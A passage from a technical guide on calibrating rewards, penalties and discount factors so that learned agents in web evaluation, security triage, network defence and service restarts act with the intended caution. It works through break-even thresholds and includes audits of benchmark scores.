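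However, a simpler reward based only on confidence produced a fatal-error rate of 12.37%. If that version also lacked severity weights, as its name suggests, the weights aren't essential for keeping fatal errors fairly low. The paper gives one figure for each version and no measure of variation between training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The evaluator can also reduce a penalty by stating low confidence. When the chance of deception is between 9% and 50%, both labels lose points on average, so the evaluator does best by stating as little confidence as possible. The severity weight then has little effect, but the label alone still determines whether the click goes ahead.

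The figures above describe the evaluator alone. In a test of one complete agent on 200 tasks, adding the trained evaluator raised the success rate from 6.5% to 28%, but the share of tasks in which the agent fell for a deception also rose, from 2% to 5.5%. That share dropped to zero when the researchers also gave the evaluator written guidance based on its past mistakes.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

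Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model has nothing to lose by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and charging t/(1−t) points for an error. Abstaining still scores 0. An answer that is correct with probability p then scores:

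p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t, so a model that maximises its score should answer above the threshold and abstain below it.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The same formula applies to containment, where OpenSec's penalty of 0.5 corresponds to a threshold of one third. A threshold of 0.9 would require a penalty of 9.

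Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for benchmarks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried training a model with it, giving the model a random threshold with each maths problem. How often the model abstained hardly changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues thought this was because so many thresholds were difficult to learn at once.

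*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight responses are wrong and the other four abstain, the wrong ones get −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which the paper found to be rare.

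The researchers removed the division by the standard deviation, but large penalties could then make training unstable. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high thresholds during training, which leaves the break-even points unchanged.

With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold. This is good evidence that the division caused much of the earlier failure.

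The model still fell short of the 90% accuracy that the highest threshold required. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy was 38 percentage points below the threshold on average, hardly better than that of a model trained without abstention. A penalty can set how confident a model should be before it answers, but reaching the required accuracy also depends on how well the model can detect its likely errors.

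Wu and colleagues had more success by training a model to state its confidence c with each answer. The reward was 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is 2cp − c², which is highest when c equals p. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.49, while stating 1 earns 0.40. The web evaluator's reward instead pushes confidence towards one extreme or the other.

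If a model states its confidence, operators can also change the threshold without retraining it. Small changes may make no difference, though. He and colleagues tested a similar model that gave its confidence only in tenths, so thresholds of 0.91 and 0.99 would have had the same effect.

### Triage and automatic containment

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, met the same problem with GRPO when training a model to sort security alerts. The alerts came from a simulated network based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The model labels each alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and a benign label closes the alert. Apart from smaller terms for citing evidence, the rewards were:

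| Label | The alert shows an attack | The alert is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

If the probability of an attack is p, closing the alert scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it to review scores 0.5p, so closing is better than review when p is below 40%. Calling the alert malicious is better than review when p is above 50%. Review is therefore best only when p is between 40% and 50%, a narrow range for a system meant to pass uncertain cases to people.

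Before GRPO, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen in training. After GRPO, it wrongly closed 57% to 86% of them across four training runs. Canale then repeated two of the runs with a penalty of 5 for closing an attack, which lowers the break-even point for closing from 40% to 15%. The rate of wrongful closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

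Canale attributes this partly to the fact that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the larger penalty in any group that contains only closures and reviews. The training signal was also weak, as at most 39 of 320 groups produced any learning. A second round of training on labelled examples worked better than GRPO, reducing wrongful closures to 13%.

In another experiment, Canale simulated letting a triage model's labels trigger containment. Under the automatic policies, a malicious label isolated the target at once if the model's stated confidence reached a threshold, and a benign label closed the alert. All other alerts went to a person. The simulation covered 73 attacks:

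| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews per day | Automatic actions per day | Wrongful automatic actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None | None |
| Automatic at 0.8 confidence | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic at 0.95 confidence | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 14 | 1.3 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed some real attacks as benign. The median times cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show how much faster automation would be on the same attacks.

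Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the share of automatic actions that were wrongful from 12.5% to about 9%. If the stated confidences were accurate, no more than 5% of actions at the higher threshold should have been wrongful. But these rates probably come from only three wrongful actions at the lower threshold and two at the higher one, so they are weak evidence about either threshold.

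A confidence threshold is useless if the model's confidence never varies. Canale's fine-tuned models output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, because every labelled example in their training data used that figure.

Some designs limit the language model's authority instead of relying on its rewards. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses a separate PPO policy, with γ at 0.99, to choose what to investigate and when to give a verdict. The language model explains the recommendation, and a person must approve any irreversible action. The PPO policy's break-even point is unclear because the paper describes the reward inconsistently. One passage gives 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, yet the reported average return is 8.74 per episode.

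Canale's recommended system sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close other alerts only when its stated confidence is at least 0.9. In the first three simulated networks, detectors caught 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. With Google's Gemini 4 handling the alerts, the other 25 also reached analysts, and the model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. But on three new networks, it closed every alert for 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decisions.

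## Checking whether a trained agent is as cautious as intended

After setting the reward weights, action penalties and discount factor γ, a designer still has to check how the trained agent behaves. The agent's score is an unreliable guide. The best-documented example is CAGE 4, a challenge in which five agents defend a company network for 500 steps per episode. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* re-ran the two defenders whose code and trained policies are public. KEEP, which finished fifth of 14 in the competition, lost an average of 187.32 points per episode, while H-MARL Expert, which came out later, lost 136.43. Most of this gap was not due to H-MARL Expert being better at keeping attackers out, though someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that it was.

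The steps below are in the order in which a team would carry them out.

### Write down the expected behaviour

Hicks and colleagues recommend specifying what counts as success before building anything, then starting with a small version of the problem that keeps its essential decisions. The team should choose measures that don't depend on the reward, and write down the values it expects. For an invented defender, these might be:

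| Measure | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Restores per episode | 2 to 5, mostly on user hosts |
| Share of Restores that hit an infected machine | At least 60% |
| Attacks that reach a server | No more than 1 in 20 |
| Time from first compromise to containment | Median below 10 steps |
| Compromised machines in the worst 5% of episodes | No more than 3 on average |

The expected number of Restores needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, so that an agent that never acts fails the test.

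Each measure also needs an exact definition. The auditors found that 45.6% of KEEP's Restores were on machines where the attacker was present just before the rebuild finished. The same Restores score 71.6% if one counts as correct whenever an alert has named the machine since its last clean-up. A difference between one defender's 46% and another's 72% might therefore come only from the definitions. The attacker was present on the defended machines 18.9% of the time, so a defender that restored machines at random would score about 19% on the first definition.

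### Vary the weights and γ together

The break-even probability for a Restore depends on both its charge and γ, so a change in one can hide a change in the other. A charge of k points instead of 1 multiplies the earlier break-even probability, (1 − γ)/(γc), by k. For a CAGE 2 user host, where the saving c is 0.1 points per step:

| Charge for Restore | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
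| 0.2 | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 53% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | Restoring never pays | 51% | 5% |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 and the charge from 1 to 5 would move the break-even point only from 53% to 51%. If the new agent restored machines about as often as the old one, a team might conclude that neither setting mattered. Training agents at all nine combinations would show that both matter. Bates and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 in their main comparisons, so their ranking of reward functions might not hold at other values of γ.

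Raising both the action penalty and the discount factor can leave the agent's best response to lasting infections unchanged but alter its best response to short ones. Suppose the company will wipe a machine in 20 steps anyway. With a Restore penalty of 1 and γ at 0.95, the agent should restore the machine now if the chance of infection is above 82%. With a penalty of 5 and γ at 0.99, it should never restore it, because doing so would save at most 1.8 points. The test episodes should therefore include both brief and lasting threats.

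### Repeat the training and the test

A trained policy usually assigns a probability to each action and chooses one at random according to those probabilities. A different choice early in an episode can change where the attacker goes next, so the same policy may do well or badly on the same network. The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the random numbers used to generate each scenario but not those used to choose the agent's actions.

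The auditors ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios, changing only the random seed used to sample its actions. Action sampling contributed a standard deviation of 59.39 points to an episode's score, and differences between scenarios contributed 21.03. Sampling accounted for 59.39²/(59.39² + 21.03²), or 88.9%, of the variance, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%.

At that level of variation, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two runs of the same policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two entries on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, it would take about 1,400 episodes of each for that gap to exceed the margin of error and suggest that the leader is the better defender.

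Some testers make the agent always take its most probable action, which removes this randomness but can change the behaviour. KEEP lost 552 points per episode in this mode, almost three times as many as when it sampled. An agent that gives waiting a 51% chance and restoring a 49% chance will restore about half the time if it samples, but never if it takes the most probable action. Its restraint depends partly on the mode, so the test should use the mode the agent will use in service.

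Retraining can change the score even more. The auditors repaired two faults in KEEP's training code, then trained it from scratch with three different seeds. They scored each result over four sampling runs:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Published KEEP policy | −191.34 |
| Retrained, seed 1 | −316.72 |
| Retrained, seed 2 | −218.71 |
| Retrained, seed 3 | −189.97 |

The retrained agents' scores differed by up to 126.7 points, and only one agent matched the published policy. Two were still improving when training stopped, so differences in learning speed may explain part of the spread. A leaderboard score describes one trained policy, and running the same training code again could produce a policy whose score differs by more than 100 points.

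The auditors also continued training the published policy against a harsher attacker, and the results were no more predictable. One run improved the policy's score against that attacker by about 70 points, while two others worsened it by 52 and 124.

### Change the attacker and the timing

The harshest attacker in the audit, called Wrecker, has the same actions as the standard one but gains full control of machines faster, returns to machines it already controls, and spends most of its time there disrupting services, which directly lowers the defender's score. Against Wrecker, the defenders' losses rose about sixfold, to 1,116 points for KEEP and 843 for H-MARL Expert. The leaderboard scores cover only the standard attacker, so anyone who read them as a measure of general security would have been badly misled.

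Both defenders intervened about as often against Wrecker as against the standard attacker. KEEP ran 74 Restores per episode against Wrecker, compared with 77 against the standard attacker, and H-MARL Expert ran 41, compared with 37. Anyone who checked only how often the agents intervened would have missed the extra losses.

Testing against a less efficient attacker can also expose faults. Wolk and colleagues tested six trained CAGE 2 defenders against a version of Meander that wastes moves on machines it already controls but can also retake machines it has lost. A defender that did nothing lost 18% less than against the original Meander, but five of the six trained defenders lost 11% to 65% more. These five had probably adapted too closely to the attackers they trained against.

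The trained defenders also depended on details of the network. When the researchers swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, losses rose by between 89% and 213%. Adding new routes between machines, which they consider a more likely mismatch in practice, did less harm.

Timing needs similar tests. Bates and colleagues recommend randomising which side moves first, and a team can also vary how long each action takes. An agent that waits for clear evidence may do well when a rebuild takes one step but act too late when the rebuild takes five.

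### Split the score into its parts

Adding up each kind of loss separately shows what the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert consists of:

| Points lost per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacker, charge for Restores | 77.5 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Standard attacker, everything else | 109.9 | 99.2 | 10.6 |
| Wrecker, charge for Restores | 74 | 41 | 33 |
| Wrecker, everything else | 1,042 | 802 | 240 |

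Against the standard attacker, the penalty for Restore actions made up 41.4% of KEEP's losses and 40.3 of the 50.89 points separating it from H-MARL Expert. The remaining 10.6 points are less than the 14.9-point difference between two runs of the same policy. These scores are therefore good evidence that H-MARL Expert restores fewer machines, but weak evidence that it protects the network better. The results against Wrecker are much stronger evidence of better protection. The auditors point out that this breakdown of the scores doesn't explain why KEEP restores more often.

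The charge also applies to Restores that the simulator discards because the agent is still busy. Both defenders normally check whether an agent is busy before giving an order, so their published scores don't include these charges. When the auditors switched off H-MARL Expert's check, it lost 145.98 more points per episode, although every action that ran was the same. Judging by the score alone, a reader would have thought the defender was half as good. KEEP lost 99.58 more points without its check, almost all of them from charges.

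The penalty can make a more accurate defender look much worse. The auditors wrote a supervisor that overrode KEEP and ordered a Restore whenever it saw an infected machine. With the supervisor, 65.2% of Restores hit an infected machine, up from 45.6%, but the score was 333 points worse. The supervisor ordered 402 Restores per episode, and only about 74 ran. When it gave orders only to idle agents, exactly the same actions ran, but the score was within 6 points of KEEP's. A tester therefore needs to log both the orders an agent gives and the actions that follow.

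### Compare observed and calculated switching points

The tester can now check whether the agent changes its behaviour at the calculated thresholds. In a simulator, the tester can estimate the chance of infection for each pattern of alerts by counting how often it comes from an infected machine. The tester then shows the agent patterns with an increasing chance of infection and notes when it starts to intervene. With a Restore penalty of 1 and γ at 0.99, it should start restoring user hosts when that chance is about 10%. If it waits until 40%, there is a fault in the reward, the learning or the calculation.

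The reward is the easiest part to check. The tester scores a short scripted episode by hand and compares the result with the simulator's total. The auditors confirmed the hidden charge by sending four Restores to a busy agent, which lost four points. With its check switched off, KEEP sent 181 Restores per episode but only about 78 ran, so KEEP lost an average of 2.3 points for each one that ran. A designer who assumed a charge of 1 point for each Restore that ran would have calculated a break-even point less than half the real one.

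If the reward is correct, the tester can write a simple policy that follows the calculated thresholds and score it with the same reward and γ as the trained agent. If the simple policy scores higher, training has failed to find the best policy. If the trained agent scores higher, the calculation has probably left something out, such as the chance that an intruder spreads from a user host to a server.

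Learning failures are easier to identify on a small problem with a known best policy. In the 50-machine Yawning Titan tests by Bates and colleagues, the attacker moved first and struck on 90% of steps, so the best possible result was an average of 0.9 compromised machines, which the defender could achieve by repairing each one immediately. All 25 agents trained on the clean-network reward achieved this, but none of the 25 trained with a penalty per compromised machine did, averaging 12.53 compromised machines. Immediate repair is the best policy under both rewards because it leaves no machine compromised at the end of a step, so the poor results with the penalty must have come from training.

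Miscounting time is a common source of errors in the calculation. KEEP's training code skips the steps on which an agent is busy and applies γ once per decision. In one test, an agent made about 352 decisions in 500 steps, so its horizon was about 42% longer in steps than if γ had been applied at every step.

### Caution, undertraining and learned inaction

An agent that seldom intervenes may be cautious, but it may also be undertrained or have learned to do nothing. These tests help to tell them apart:

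| Test | Cautious | Undertrained | Learned to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence of an attack | Intervenes above a consistent threshold | Responds erratically | Doesn't respond |
| More training | Behaves much the same | Behaves differently | Usually stays passive |
| Different training seeds | Similar thresholds | Widely varying behaviour | May be passive with some seeds and active with others |
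| Comparison with a simple rule, on the same reward | Scores at least as well | Often scores worse | Scores worse, unless inaction is the best policy |

The audit shows that comparing agents too early in training can lead someone to choose the worse method. The auditors trained KEEP with and without its check for busy agents, using four seeds, and tested every version with the check on. After 100 updates to the policy, the agents trained with the check lost an average of 2,211 points, while those trained without it lost 998. After 200 updates, the agents trained with the check were ahead for all four seeds, and they stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 400 updates.

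An agent's score can nearly stop improving before training is complete. One agent lost 399 points after 800 updates and 360 after 1,200, which could look like a plateau, but it lost only 190 after 2,000.

A tester needs to know the score for doing nothing to judge whether an agent should be passive. In CAGE 4, a defender that does nothing loses 6,593 points per episode, so a passive agent there has clearly failed to learn. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) describe a case where inaction scored well in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained defenders in a simulator, then tested them on a cyber range (a realistic practice network) with 37 virtual machines. The defenders could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

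The researchers ran 134 two-hour episodes with two versions of an automated attacker. The "Guided" version headed for the payroll server, and the "Exploratory" version roamed more widely. These are the average losses when simulated staff were also using the network:

| Defender | Guided: from attacks | Guided: from defending | Exploratory: from attacks | Exploratory: from defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
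| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Rule that acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Trained without alert errors | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Trained with alert errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing had the lowest total loss, slightly lower than the human operators' loss. An agent that learned to do nothing against this attacker would have been following its reward correctly. If the network's owners found that unacceptable, they would need to change the reward weights, since more training wouldn't help.

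Nyberg and colleagues report attack losses separately from losses caused by the agent's own actions, so a reader can calculate how large that change would have to be. The better of the two trained agents prevented 2,883 − 1,655 = 1,228 points of attack losses but lost 4,157 through its own actions. Attack losses would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the agent to beat doing nothing. Against the Exploratory attacker, the agent already beat doing nothing and would still have done so if attack losses counted 29% less.

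### What a simulator cannot show

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. First, the simulated machines, users and attackers may behave differently from real ones. Second, the agent's observations, actions, time steps and rewards may represent the problem badly. An agent can also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator.

In the cyber range tests, simulating ordinary staff roughly doubled the rate of false alerts. Against the Guided attacker, the rule and the two trained agents lost 80% to 109% more points when staff were present, mainly because they shut down or isolated machines unnecessarily. The human operators handled false alerts much better, although only five operators took part.

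The two trained agents also show that a simulator's settings can affect restraint as much as the reward does. They had the same reward, but one trained with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate of false alerts and missed attacks. The agent trained with imperfect alerts waited on 94% of steps, while the other waited on 85%.

This restraint made the results of the agent trained with errors less predictable. Against the Exploratory attacker with no staff present, it lost 7,779 points on average, while the other agent lost 12,422. But the standard deviation of its losses was 5,723 points, compared with 955 for the other agent, partly because it sometimes let the attacker into the staff computers. An owner who mainly wanted to avoid very bad episodes would need to compare the agents' worst episodes before choosing one.

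A cyber range only approximates real conditions. The staff followed schedules, the attacker was a software tool, and the losses came from importance ratings for each machine rather than measured harm to a business. Real attackers may also study the defender and provoke it into shutting down machines.

Some of the measures are also unavailable on a live network. Bates and colleagues note that their count of compromised machines uses information that only a simulator has. Before giving an agent control, a team can have it recommend actions without carrying them out, and ask analysts to investigate a sample of its recommendations and of the alerts it ignored. The team can then estimate how often the agent would intervene unnecessarily or miss an attack, but not how an attacker would respond to its actions.

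### What a reviewer should ask to see

The auditors examined five published comparisons of CAGE 4 defenders or attackers. None gave all the information needed to tell whether its scores were comparable with others: which trained policy produced each score, how the testers sampled its actions, what they scored, and which attacker it faced. For an agent that someone proposes to use, a reviewer should ask for:

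1. The expected behaviour, written before training, with the definition of each measure.
2. The exact version of the code and the trained policy, and whether the policy is a published one or a retrained copy.
3. The reward as the code calculates it, including γ, the length of a step, and at least one episode scored by hand.
4. The results and learning curves of every training run, including the poor ones.
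5. The number of test episodes, the random seeds, how the agent picks its actions, and what any "±" measures. One published table gives KEEP's score as ±1.42, which is the spread between three runs of 500 episodes. The spread between single episodes is usually at least 50 points.
6. The scores of a defender that does nothing and of a simple rule, under the same conditions.
7. The orders given and the actions that ran, for each type of machine, with the share that were needed.
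8. The score split into its parts, and the average of the worst 5% of episodes.
9. Results against attackers, networks and timings that the agent did not meet in training.
10. The calculated and observed switching points, with an explanation for any that disagree.

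## A worked design for an agent that restarts services

Suppose a company wants an agent that monitors its online services and restarts the faulty ones. The numbers here are illustrative. Once a minute, the agent either restarts a service or waits. A restart causes an immediate loss of 20 units and fixes any fault. A real fault causes a loss of 1 unit a minute, starting in the next minute. Without a restart, staff fix the fault with probability 0.02 each minute, so it lasts 50 minutes on average. When an alarm goes off, the agent gets one diagnosis, which gives the probability that the fault is real, and no further evidence.

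### How sure the agent should be

A real fault left to the staff has a discounted cost of γ/(1 − 0.98γ). Restarting is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault, multiplied by this cost, exceeds 20:

probability of a real fault > 20(1 − 0.98γ)/γ

| Discount factor γ, per minute | Cost of a real fault left to staff | Probability needed to restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 47.6 | 0.42 |
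| 0.99 | 33.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 13.8 | Never restarts |

If γ is below about 0.971, the agent should leave a fault to the staff even when it is certain there is one. In *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*, Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026) find the same effect in a more general model, where the controller learns the system's condition only by restarting it. They prove that if the system tends to get worse over time, an optimal policy is to restart it once a set time has passed since the last restart. If γ is low enough, that time can be infinite, which means the controller never restarts the system.

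Changing the length of a step can have the same effect as lowering γ. If the agent decides every second instead of every minute, the team has to convert the fault cost to 1/60 of a unit, the chance of a staff fix to about 0.034%, and γ from 0.999 to 0.999983 to keep the break-even probability at 0.42. If the team converts everything except γ, 0.999 per second is equivalent to about 0.94 per minute, and the agent never restarts anything. If it converts everything except the fault cost, the break-even probability falls to 0.007, and the agent restarts services on almost any alarm.

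The formula also assumes that waiting brings no new evidence. If one more minute would show for certain whether the fault is real, the expected penalty for waiting would be 1 + 0.98 × 20 = 20.6 units for a real fault and zero for a false alarm. Without discounting, restarting at once would be better only if the probability of a real fault were above 20/20.6, or about 0.97. Most monitoring data are less conclusive, so the right threshold on a live system would usually lie between 0.42 and 0.97.

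A scheduled restart raises the threshold too. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) shows that when a defender must recover every machine within a fixed time, the confidence needed for an early recovery never falls as the deadline approaches. In the restart example, with γ at 0.999, an agent that knows a service is due to restart in 30 minutes should be 89% sure before acting, and with 25 minutes or less to go, it should wait for the scheduled restart.

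### Load on dependent services

Restarting a service can make the services that call it time out and retry, which adds to their load. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) used Alibaba's records to measure how far this spreads. One restart affected a median of 8 services, 59 at the 99th percentile and 177 at most.

Suppose each restart adds a penalty of 0.5 units per dependent service. Faults also cause timeouts and retries, so suppose a real fault adds a penalty of 0.01 units a minute per dependent service. With n dependent services and γ at 0.999, the break-even probability is 0.021 × (20 + 0.5n)/(1 + 0.01n).

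| Dependent services | Load from restarts and faults | Load from restarts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 59 | 0.65 | Never restarts |
| 177 | 0.82 | Never restarts |

If the designer measures the load only when the agent restarts something, the agent will never repair the services that most others depend on. Doubling the weight on load has a milder effect if the reward also counts the load from faults. It raises the break-even probability from 0.47 to 0.51 for a service with 8 dependents, and from 0.65 to 0.76 for one with 59.

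Some precautions are easier to enforce outside the reward. In Bindschaedler's system, language-model agents propose repairs, and a separate program checks each proposal before carrying it out. The program restarts a service with more than 20 callers only after its traffic has been diverted. In simulation, these controls cut the rate of harm caused by the agents from 77% to 4%.

Microsoft has put a similar trade-off into production. *Deoxys* (2024) describes a system that chooses repairs for unhealthy cloud machines. Redeploying the virtual machines on a faulty computer sometimes means less downtime than rebooting it, but uses more of the cluster's capacity. The system therefore reboots whenever redeploying would save no more than 1 unit of predicted downtime. In an offline simulation, this avoided 3% of redeployments. Microsoft keeps the size of the unit confidential, so outsiders can't tell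 how much extra downtime the rule allows.

### Counting the same downtime twice

The 20-unit penalty for a restart has two parts. Fifteen units account for the requests that fail during the minute the service is down. The other 5 cover effects that the simulator doesn't measure, such as lost caches and the time an engineer spends reviewing the restart. If the simulator already deducts the 15 units as downtime, the extra penalty per restart should be 5.

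A designer could easily use the full 20 from a list of incident costs as the charge. The agent would then lose 35 units per restart, plus the load on dependent services. For a service with 8 dependents, the break-even probability would rise from 0.47 to 0.76.

Suppose 100 alarms come from services with 8 dependents. The chance of a real fault is 10% for 40 of them, 60% for 30 and 90% for the remaining 30, so 49 faults are real on average. These are the expected results, using the true costs in both columns:

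| | Charge of 5 | Charge of 20, downtime counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 60 | 30 |
| Share of restarts that cure a real fault | 75% | 90% |
| Real faults left to staff | 4 | 22 |
| Total cost | 1,646 | 1,851 |

The double charge halves the number of restarts and makes each one more likely to be justified, but the company loses about 12% more. A team that tracked only unnecessary restarts would think the agent had improved.

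*EchoWM* (2026), which covers an agent that puts mobile-network carriers to sleep to save energy, counts running power separately from the energy used by each switch. Running power depends on whether the carrier is active or asleep, and the active total includes the power used while waking up. This avoids double counting as long as the switching figure leaves out that waking power.

To find out what the reward already includes, the restart team can set the extra penalty to zero, restart one healthy service in the simulator and measure how many units of reward the agent loses. With 8 dependents, the loss should be 15 + 4 = 19. The extra penalty should cover only what that total leaves out.

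### Final settings

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Time between decisions | 1 minute |
| Discount factor | 0.999 per minute |
| Real fault | 1 unit a minute, plus 0.01 for each dependent service |
| Downtime during a restart | 15 units, counted by the simulator |
| Load caused by a restart | 0.5 units for each dependent service |
| Extra charge per restart | 5 units |
| Hard limit | 5 restarts of any one service per week |
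| Services with more than 20 callers | Divert traffic before restarting |

A γ of 0.999 keeps the break-even probability close to its undiscounted value. A γ of 0.99 might make learning easier, but the agent would then leave many probable faults to the staff.

The weekly limit comes from an availability target. *MERLINS* (Soussi, Christopoulou and colleagues, 2023) does a similar calculation for a 5G test network, where an agent restarts or moves network functions to disrupt attackers. A target of 99.999% allows about six seconds of downtime a week, which the paper converts to 82 restarts or 17 moves per service. The company's restarts take a minute each, so even one a week would miss that target. A target of 99.9% allows about ten minutes, and the design reserves half of that for faults.

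With a weekly limit, the best action depends on how many restarts remain, so the agent has to observe that number. *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem because its service-quality limits apply to averages over time. It gives the agent an extra state that tracks past violations.

### Results that would block release

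The team trains ten agents with these settings and tests each on 1,000 new alarms, following the checking procedure in the previous section. Each service has 8 dependents unless the table gives another number. The break-even tests use alarms across the full range of probabilities, with plenty of restarts left in the weekly allowance.

| Test | Expected result | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
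| Total cost of one restart, scored by hand | 24 units | Any other total |
| Break-even probability, 8 dependents | 0.47 | Below 0.40 or above 0.55 in any training run |
| Break-even probability, 59 dependents | 0.65 | Below 0.55 or above 0.75 in any training run |
| Restarts per 100 alarms | 60 | Fewer than 50 or more than 70 |
| Share of restarts that cure a real fault | 75% | Below 70% |
| Real faults left to staff, per 100 alarms | 4 | More than 8 |
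| Total cost per 100 alarms | 1,646 units | More than the company's existing restart rule, or over 5% more than a rule that restarts above the break-even probability |
| Restarts of one service in a week | No more than 5 | Any week with 6 |
| One-second steps, with every setting converted | Same break-even probabilities | A change of more than 0.05 |

The agent that counts downtime twice would pass the test on justified restarts, at 90%, but fail the tests on the number of restarts and the faults left to staff.

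The team should calculate the share of justified restarts from the restarts that the agent carries out, not from all its decisions. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, trained an agent to repair faults in a test system of 41 services. It escalated incidents to staff in 36.5% of decisions. Its false-repair rate was 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook that never escalated. If these rates cover all decisions, as the formula for the limit implies, then about 17.6% of the repairs it carried out were false, hardly better than the runbook. Dai and colleagues also compare methods at similar escalation rates, which is a fairer test.

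Their agent also exceeded its 10% limit. The standard deviation across five training runs was only 0.3 percentage points, so random variation in training doesn't explain the excess. A team with a firm 10% limit should have blocked its release.

Comparing the agent with the existing restart rule matters because a weak baseline can make any agent look good. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) retested a published agent that decides how many copies of a service to run. When monitoring data arrived ten seconds late, the agent's cost was 965 units lower than the cost of the simple controller supplied with its simulator. The advantage shrank to 23 units against an equivalent of the standard controller in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services. The Kubernetes-style controller did better than the agent in the other three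 conditions, including normal operation.

The same agent shows why the team should count restarts separately from the total cost. Its reward weighted meeting service targets at 0.90, resource costs at 0.09 and reconfigurations at 0.01. In normal conditions, the agent made about 1,500 reconfigurations per test period, while the simple controller made 56. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on reconfigurations to 0.30 and rescored the same runs, the simple controller's lead grew from 99 to 487 units.

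To find out whether a larger penalty would reduce restarts, the team has to retrain the agent, because rescoring old runs doesn't show how an agent trained on the new weights would behave. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another study of automatic scaling, changed each reward weight by 50% in both directions and recalculated the scores. Changing the weight on service targets moved the agent's average score by 0.449, and changing the weight on stable scaling moved it by 0.055. The agent's behaviour stayed the same, so these figures only measure how sensitive the score is to each weight.

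### When a broken machine costs nothing

In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) varied both the failure penalty and γ in a simulated maintenance task with six machine bearings and one repair crew over 8,000 steps. A working bearing costs 1 unit a step to run, a repair costs 25, and each failure costs between 100 and 10,000. They trained DQN agents with three random seeds and compared them with a planner that avoids failures regardless of cost. The agents' results below are for γ = 0.99. The "never repairs" column follows from the bearings' recorded lifetimes.

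| Penalty per failure | Planner's cost | Agents' cost | Agents' failures | Cost if nobody ever repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49,176 | 8,134 | 6 | 8,134 |
| 500 | 49,176 | 10,534 | 6 | 10,534 |
| 1,000 | 49,176 | 13,534 | 6 | 13,534 |
| 5,000 | 49,176 | 37,534 | 6 | 37,534 |
| 10,000 | 49,176 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 67,534 |

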